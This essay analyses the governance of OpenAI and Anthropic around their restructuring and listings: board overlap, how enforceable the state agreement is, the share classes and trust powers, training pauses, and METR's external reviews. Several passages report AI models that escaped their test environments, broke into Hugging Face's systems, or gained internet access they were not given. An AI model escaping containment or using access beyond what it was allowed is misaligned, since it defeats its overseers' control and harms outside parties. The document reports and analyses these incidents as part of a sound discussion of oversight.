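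In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI may have breached the mission-only rule, citing this and other incidents. The attack is good evidence that OpenAI's precautions failed, but it doesn't show that directors weighed profit against safety, since careless managers at a pure nonprofit could make the same mistakes. It would be more useful to know whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but it has not published what the committee knew beforehand.

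The committee may not be equipped to find such things out itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that any Foundation staff work on overseeing the company. Bret Taylor testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety".

The scope of the mission-only rule is also unclear. OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", and the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is not public. A decision about lobbying against a safety law, for instance, might fall outside the rule, and directors could then weigh shareholders' returns. HCA and North Carolina went to court over a similar gap in the Mission Health contract.

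### Can the same people oversee themselves?

At closing, all eight of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

The second director to serve only the Foundation is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique of OpenAI, calls this the bare minimum because it left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

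Those nine directors are a majority of the Foundation's board, so when it decides whether to dismiss the company's directors, they are largely deciding whether to dismiss themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and shared directors do know what the company is doing. The agreement requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, but training does not remove the conflict. The Danish research also found that companies did better financially when their foundations kept more distance from them.

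Christiano's appointment may matter more for the committee than for the full board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee now includes someone who has publicly said that present precautions fall short, though one member cannot halt a release alone.

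### Who can enforce the terms?

Disputes under California's agreement with OpenAI go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement has no end date, and ending it requires written consent from both OpenAI and the attorney general. This is an improvement on Steward's promises in Massachusetts, which expired.

The Foundation's control could end before the agreement does, because it lasts only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's own board decides whether to give them up. The attorney general would get 21 days' notice of a change of control or a cut in the rights of those shares, but has no veto under the agreement. To stop either one, he would have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duty to the charity or the terms of the deal. A later attorney general might not want to try, or might agree to end the arrangement.

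The agreement also sets no fines and creates no standing independent monitor like the one that reviews Mission Health. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only for transactions that require notice. For everything else, he relies on regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and on what they choose to tell him.

Members of the public cannot enforce it. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, asked California for "relator" status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

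Musk also brought a federal case seeking to remove Altman and undo the conversion. A judge dismissed it in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late, as Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) reported. The dismissal removed a threat to the restructuring but did not settle whether the restructuring was fair to the charity. Musk was an awkward person to represent the public interest because he owned a competitor, xAI, but the trial did produce the testimony from Kolter and Taylor.

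California may still act. Bracy and Aguilar wrote in July 2026 that Bonta's office, in response to their public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. This suggests that the state has kept monitoring the company since it signed, though an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

### Did the nonprofit receive enough?

Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organizations. The coalition disputes the value that OpenAI's nonprofit received and cites California's health conversions as a precedent. In one of these, Blue Cross of California ended up giving its entire 80 percent stake in WellPoint to charity.

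Comparing that 80 percent directly with the Foundation's 26 percent would be unfair to OpenAI, because its nonprofit had been granting investors a claim on future profits since 2019. The nonprofit's main asset was the right to profits above the caps, and the dispute is about how much that right was worth.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He reasoned that the nonprofit was selling its claim on the outcome in which AGI succeeds and the company is worth trillions. The price of that claim is the right part of the deal to question, but whether it was fair depends heavily on how likely that outcome is. If it is very unlikely, the nonprofit's 26 percent could be generous. Outsiders also cannot check the price properly without the terms of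 the caps and the warrant.

Public scrutiny probably increased the value of the stake the Foundation received. In January 2025 the press reported a stake of about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the closing valuation of about $500 billion, that share would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. The Foundation received $130 billion, so the company's growth alone does not explain the increase. Scrutiny had a similar effect at Health Net.

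Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser rather than simply accept OpenAI's valuation, and the nonprofit's board had its own advisers. But Bonta relied on information from OpenAI when he gave his consent, including its assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit.

OpenAI disputes that the charity lost out. In a May letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that it was meeting all its legal obligations and that many of its opponents' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". Before the deal closed, OpenAI promoted the fact that the charity would both keep control and hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. Most converting hospitals offered their communities one or the other. The endowment is more than three times what all American conversion foundations together held in 2018.

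So far the Foundation has spent little of its wealth. Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no timetable. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That was about 0.5 percent of its stake, which was worth close to $200 billion by September, and a tenth of what a private foundation would have to pay out. A new foundation needs time to hire staff, and shares in an unlisted company are harder to turn into cash, though a stock market listing would remove that second reason for spending slowly.

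### Plans for a listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering. It said a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans would be easier as a private company. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

The following month, Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026. In an interview covered by Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety. He may have been sincere, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Dina reported that its losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in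 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

OpenAI also has a financial reason not to wait too long to go public. Of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed to invest in 2026, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. As with the 2024 funding that would have become debt, investors are using funding terms to influence the company's legal form before they have any vote on its board.

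The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI fully explain its governance risks before it lists. The coalition argues partly that the Foundation might put its mission ahead of the share price. Investors would see that as a risk, although the charity's beneficiaries would see it as the Foundation's purpose. Clear disclosure would help both groups, because investors who bought shares knowing that the Foundation could halt a product would have less reason to complain if it did.

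Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a public offering. Bankers or large investors might ask OpenAI to weaken them in return for a higher price. The Foundation's board would decide whether to agree, and most of its members also run the company that would receive the money.

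## What did Anthropic's 2026 listing keep and change?

After Anthropic's listing, a trust with no financial stake in the company still elects most of its directors. The listing also gave the company's seven founders a majority of the other votes through a single share that has no claim on profits. Public investors received a claim on profits but almost no control. Commentators report that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, though the exact terms are unconfirmed.

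Anthropic has been a company since its founding in 2021, so no charity gave up its assets in the listing, and no attorney general imposed conditions, as two did at OpenAI. Anthropic itself designed the protections for its mission.

### The trust Anthropic set up in 2023

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it argued that PBC status was not enough. That status lets directors protect the public, but shareholders still elect them, can remove or sue them, and often pay them in shares. Anthropic expected AI to cause large harms to people who never deal with the company, and those people have no such influence over its directors.

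The trust was meant to change whom the directors answer to. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some directors. The share of the board it elects was to grow in stages to a majority within four years. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the trustees resemble the head of a nonprofit because, unlike the executives they oversee, they cannot take home the money that lower quality would save.

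Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene only in rare decisions, such as whether its leaders check a new model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary business, where it said profit and public benefit usually went together. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the 2026 filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy.

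The terms that Anthropic announced in 2023 entitled the trust only to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. If the trust objected, it would have to persuade the directors it had elected, or replace them. This is weaker than the power of OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release itself. Press accounts sometimes describe the trust as more powerful. A Wall Street Journal article, which Bilanz published in translation as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust could block major decisions.

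Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from the original group. Another original trustee, Paul Christiano, had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The other current trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

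### A record offering

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and fell to $88.91 the next day.

The offering raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Some suppliers bought shares in a private sale at the same time. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after costs (Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026)). The bank Compartamos, by contrast, received no money from its listing.

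### What each class of share can do

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
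| F | The founders' company, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The F share does not lose power when Anthropic issues more stock. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' combined shares are roughly a tenth of the company, and they would keep their 50.1 percent of the vote even if they gave nearly all of those shares away. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

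Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes have trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that unequal votes don't usually hurt investors, although the companies able to insist on them may simply be the most sought-after ones. The returns don't show how founder control affects a social mission, because most of these founders were free to pursue profit.

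The F share benefits Anthropic's mission most clearly in a takeover attempt. If the board refuses a high bid, disappointed shareholders cannot elect directors who will accept it, as long as the founders and the trust both oppose the sale.

The founders could also use their votes against the mission. Delaware law generally lets holders of a simple majority of the voting shares drop PBC status, and the founders alone hold that majority. The board would have to propose the change first, so the founders would normally need the support of some directors elected by the trust.

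### Who elects the seven directors

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked out who had elected each director shortly before the listing. The right-hand column follows from the voting rules in the prospectus, if the board still has seven seats.

| Director in October 2026 | Elected before the listing by | Elected after the listing by |
|---|---|---|
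| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | Shareholders generally, with the founders holding 50.1% |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Common shareholders | The same |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors with preferred shares | The same |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant | The trust | The trust |

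Outside investors therefore lost influence over the board. In 2023 Anthropic created a seat for them so that the board would represent their views "into the future". The founders now decide who fills that seat, unless they disagree with each other.

The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but its delay in filling a vacancy left it without one for months in 2026. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote.

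Anthropic keeps its two governing bodies more separate than OpenAI does. None of Anthropic's four trustees was a company director in October, whereas the OpenAI Foundation shares most of its directors with the company it oversees. A trustee voting to replace an Anthropic director is therefore not voting on their own job. But trustees who do not attend board meetings depend on others to tell them what the company is doing.

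### Can the founders overrule the trust?

The trust is a strong protection only if the people it restrains cannot abolish it. Under the original design described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees and the stockholders could agree to amend the trust, as could the trustees and the directors until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time.

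Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". It reasoned that an experimental structure was unlikely to be right the first time and that stockholders needed some defence against trustees who misused their power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had published neither the size of the supermajority nor the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check whether it could.

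The F share would change the arithmetic of such a vote, if it counts towards the supermajority. Suppose that amending the trust takes a proportion *s* of all the votes. The founders bring 50.1 percent, so the proportion of Class A votes they need is

(*s* − 0.501) / 0.499.

To reach a two-thirds supermajority, the founders would need a third of the Class A votes, some of which they own themselves. A 75 percent threshold would require half of the Class A votes, and a 90 percent threshold would require 80 percent of them. Investors could not reach any of these thresholds without the founders. The F share would then protect the trust from outside shareholders, but it would also make the founders the people best placed to end the trust.

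But the rules may have changed with the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the preliminary prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. This fits a September report by Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that employees' shares would break ties on some issues. The exact terms are unconfirmed, including the majority needed among employees, whether public shareholders have any say, and whether an override could end the trust or only reverse a particular decision.

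Anthropic did make these terms easier to check. It filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with the prospectus in October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Less than three weeks earlier, the LessWrong post had criticized the trust agreement for being secret. This disclosure is the listing's most concrete benefit so far for the trust's critics.

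If employees do hold the deciding vote, they may be a good check on the founders, since many could find work elsewhere and some joined because of the mission. But Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's employees helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023, and that most of the directors who had removed him soon left. Anthropic's workforce will also change. Inventors became more likely to leave after the listings that Bernstein studied, and an Anthropic employee who joins a rival loses the Class E stock.

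### What happens as founders leave

The founders vote the F share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60 percent of the F share's votes would count in favour too, so the other shareholders would in effect decide.

The share lapses once the number of the seven founders still in their joint company has stayed below three for 90 days. Until then, its voting power does not shrink as founders leave. If only three remained, any two who agreed could cast 50.1 percent of the vote.

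The trust's share does not expire, so after the founders' share lapsed, the trust would still elect the majority of directors, and Class A shareholders would elect the rest by ordinary vote. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust would no longer face a dominant group of voters, so its most important test may come many years after the listing, under trustees not yet chosen.

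### The public benefit fund and the founders' pledges

Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price they were worth about $70 billion, well above the roughly $40 billion that all American conversion foundations held in 2018. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth more than twice as much, but OpenAI's nonprofit received it in exchange for a claim on profits that it already owned. Anthropic's contribution was voluntary because it had no charitable assets to repay.

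It also means that charity law did not require Anthropic to set up an independent foundation for a similar purpose. According to Bilanz, the fund can donate to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. The second category could be very broad. The fund might be able to support a hospital or safety research that Anthropic would otherwise have paid for, but the research grant would save the company money. How much the public gains therefore depends on who approves the grants and how much the fund has to disclose.

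Like a conversion foundation that holds shares, the fund gains when Anthropic's share price rises. But Class N stock has no vote, so the fund cannot press Anthropic to put profit first or to be more cautious.

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. At the offer price, that would be about $16 billion each, or more than $110 billion in all. The F share makes the pledge easier to keep because the founders can give away shares without losing control. Charities may not get to vote some of the donated shares. Rijo found two agreements that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of charities that own Anthropic stock.

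The pledges may weaken the founders' personal reasons to put profit first, since each would keep only 20 cents of every extra dollar. But a founder who cares about the causes that will receive the other 80 cents still has a motive to raise the share price, and could sincerely believe the motive is charitable. Compartamos's nonprofit owners had the same motive when they left interest rates high.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

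Several companies that sell Anthropic computing power also own part of it. Their Class N shares carry no votes but generally become Class A stock if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12 percent. Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the listing, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion.

The suppliers have more influence through their contracts than through their shares. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, though Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version. Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of equipment rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt every quarter instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with notes on those terms, it would owe about $1.56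 billion after five years.

HealthOne was in a similar position in Denver, where its equal partner was also the venture's lender and landlord. The comparison is limited because that partner also ran the hospitals, while Google and Broadcom do not run Anthropic. But even with a trust controlling the board, directors could still have little room to turn down revenue because earlier contracts had already committed the money.

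Anthropic's computing commitments totaled $895.4 billion, according to an amended November filing reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate of $17.0 billion a quarter, though revenue was growing by more than 40 percent a quarter. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third after spending $5 billion on short-term computing.

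Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and the share sales would bring that to almost $250 billion. That could pay for a long delay to one product, particularly as existing models would continue to earn money. But it covers less than 30 percent of the commitments. Customers, lenders or new investors would have to provide the remaining $650 billion or so.

In a Fortune commentary, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This is a better test than asking who formally holds that authority, but it is hard to run from outside because a company short of money may never propose a pause.

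### How much discretion is too much?

Anthropic defends its structure partly on commercial grounds. It argues that it must build the most advanced models to do useful safety research, and that it needs commercial success to pay for them. If so, the money from the listing serves the mission, and the special shares let Anthropic raise it without giving investors control. The charities that became microfinance banks made much the same argument about growth.

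Critics worry that the people who decide what the mission requires would also pay for it. Ortutay reported that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Google's 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding and which critics say the company abandoned. Anthropic's commitment is considerably stronger because its purpose is in its charter and a trust elects most of its board. But an outsider can't tell from the charter's purpose or the trust's power over the board what would count as Anthropic failing its mission.

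Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body that lacks expertise in AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds support this view. In 2023 they included Christiano, who had founded a research group on AI alignment, but the four in office at the listing came from global health, national security, economics and physics. They may be better at judging whether executives are being honest than whether a model is dangerous, though they could appoint directors or hire advisers who know AI safety.

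The trustees choose their own successors, as happens at most of the Danish foundations that control companies. Trustees elected by shareholders would hardly be independent of them. Enforcement is a harder problem, because few people can act if the trustees neglect their duty. John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped to design the trust, wrote with colleagues in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held large enough stakes for long enough, but the public could not. If those terms still apply, the parties who can enforce the trust are the ones it was set up to restrain.

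Gadinis applies his argument about monitoring to Anthropic, writing that its mission "needs machinery". OpenAI at least has to meet regularly with an attorney general, who can take it to court. Anthropic could come closer to that level of oversight by having an outsider assess its public benefit each year and publishing the result. Delaware law allows this but does not require it.

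## How far do the findings carry over to AI developers?

The findings suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep doing the safety work that customers pay for, but that their willingness to hold back a profitable model is much less secure. The evidence supports only moderate confidence in this prediction, because the studies followed organizations that deliver a service, while part of an AI developer's mission is restraint, and rivals can undo some of what one careful company achieves.

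### Where the companies stand on each predictor

| Predictor | OpenAI | Anthropic | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between mission and profit | Good for reliability, poor for restraint | The same | Moderate |
| Market power | Close rivals | Close rivals | Low |
| How easily outsiders can measure the mission | Poor | Poor, though one evaluator has inside access | Moderate |
| Finances and conduct beforehand | Fast growth, repeated changes of structure | Fast growth, a steadier structure | Low |
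| Who holds control | Strong powers, overlapping boards | Separate trustees, whom others may overrule | Low |
| Enforceable conditions | Yes, with no expiry date | None comparable | Low |
| Outside regulation | New and mostly about disclosure | The same | Low |

Customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak data or damage their systems, so a lot of safety work earns money. It also helps with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits chose the company because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This sort of safety work resembles a hospital's profitable surgical beds, while holding back a model that is ready to sell is more like keeping an unprofitable psychiatric ward open.

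The conflict is especially clear in Anthropic's prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve the next generation of AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But Amodei wants to slow that process down.

Insurers with a large market share raised premiums after converting. AI developers are less able to raise prices, since Amodei says the leading American companies are only a few months apart. But close competition also leaves them less surplus to pay for delays. The insurance studies measured prices, so they offer little evidence about which effect matters more.

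Outsiders can test a released model and count published papers, but they cannot easily see how much computing power a company gives to safety research or how close an unreleased model came to doing harm. If the hospital pattern holds, companies will protect their public test results better than the safety work outsiders cannot see. Companies also set many of their own standards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update can tighten or loosen a threshold, but a company that sets its own thresholds can change them when they become expensive to meet.

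An AI developer's conduct before it converts or lists may be a useful guide to its later conduct, since microfinance lenders and CareFirst changed course before any conversion or listing. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns before any listing, while Anthropic has kept its basic form. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he has an interest in saying so, and nobody outside the company has added up those sacrifices.

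Compartamos's charitable owners had substantial formal control and still left interest rates high, so the powers of OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust don't justify much confidence until those bodies use them against the companies' financial interests. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on enforceable conditions because a state can take it to court.

### Why restraint is harder to preserve than a hospital service

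An AI developer can describe almost any pace of development as part of its mission, whereas a hospital cannot easily do the same when it closes its emergency room. Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to pull rivals towards good practices, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Someone who believes this could sincerely defend either a delay or an early release, so outsiders would struggle to tell a change of judgement from mission drift.

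The benefits of an AI developer's restraint are also hard to measure. Researchers can count emergency visits before and after a hospital converts, but they can't observe the accidents a developer prevented by delaying a model.

The failures that matter most may also be too rare to measure. Suppose a company's carelessness doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 2 percent. The chance of five years without one falls only from 95 percent to 90 percent, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the company had not become careless. Joynt's study of hospital conversions could compare death rates across millions of patients. Hospital managers could also learn from their mistakes, for instance by reversing harmful staff cuts, but there might be no chance to do that after a severe enough AI accident.

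If an AI developer delays a dangerous capability, a competitor may release it instead. Hospitals rarely face this problem, because a nonprofit hospital that keeps treating uninsured patients helps them even if every competitor turns them away. If the AI developer's rival carries on at the same speed, waiting can delay the capability's release by no more than the developer's lead. A company with a two-month lead that waits six months delays the capability by two months and ends up four months behind. Waiting also has benefits that don't depend on rivals, such as stopping the company's own model from escaping or being stolen.

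*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Their employers' interests probably influenced some of them, but the statement is good evidence that people in the industry see competition as a real constraint.

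The need for capital adds to the pressure. A converted hospital might need $50 million for new buildings, while Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Both may have to keep raising money from investors, who can ask for looser rules each time.

### What could make it easier

Most converting hospitals were in financial trouble, and some of their cuts may have been unavoidable. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing fast, so a short delay is unlikely to threaten their survival. Neither company sold itself to a chain. The people who shaped the two companies' missions still run them, whereas the people who cared most about a hospital's mission often left with the sale money when it converted.

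Skilled researchers have more bargaining power than hospital aides because rivals want to hire them. Estrada reported that calls to slow AI development followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over safety in September 2026. Resignations can embarrass a company, but they also remove the people most likely to object next time.

An AI executive may also suffer from a safety failure, unlike a hospital executive who never needs the psychiatric ward. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, this would increase the executive's personal loss from poor quality. The effect is weaker if executives think a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

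### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

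This was more than investors had reason to expect. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The announcement is therefore some evidence that Anthropic has kept its mission, though the company may have made the decision before the listing could affect it.

The six-week delay probably does little to slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes the weights harder to steal, a benefit the estimate doesn't include.

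As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. This wait could matter more than the training delay because it applies to every such model. Lifland estimates that if the practice continued throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

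Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support. They attribute the modest delay to researchers being able to keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He calls the 14 days a "first small step" and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop altogether.

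Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to the Reuters report cited in Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Investors may have welcomed the caution or decided that it would cost little. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, or to predict how they would react to a delay that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

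### OpenAI's pauses and dismissals

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the slowdown, which is early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. By 10 September, OpenAI was selling a product built on Astra to financial firms. Its safeguards may have been ready by then, but the slowdown evidently did not keep the model off the market for long.

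A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes are better evidence of mission retention than the pause because they outlasted it.

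Both pauses followed incidents, when carrying on would have been embarrassing as well as risky. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A training pause in September may therefore have been a smaller sacrifice than usual. Siddiqui adds that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach.

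On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the complaint was about how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

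The public facts aren't enough to tell who is right. But outside evaluators need employees who will speak frankly to them, and the three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If it did, the damage could last whether or not OpenAI had valid grounds for the dismissals.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic claimed in its August risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".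 A low risk that depends on limited capability is poor evidence that the mission is secure, because that protection disappears as models improve.

The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not remove anything. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

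Anthropic can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for a company worried about a race, but the removal means readers must largely take METR's word for its conclusions. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

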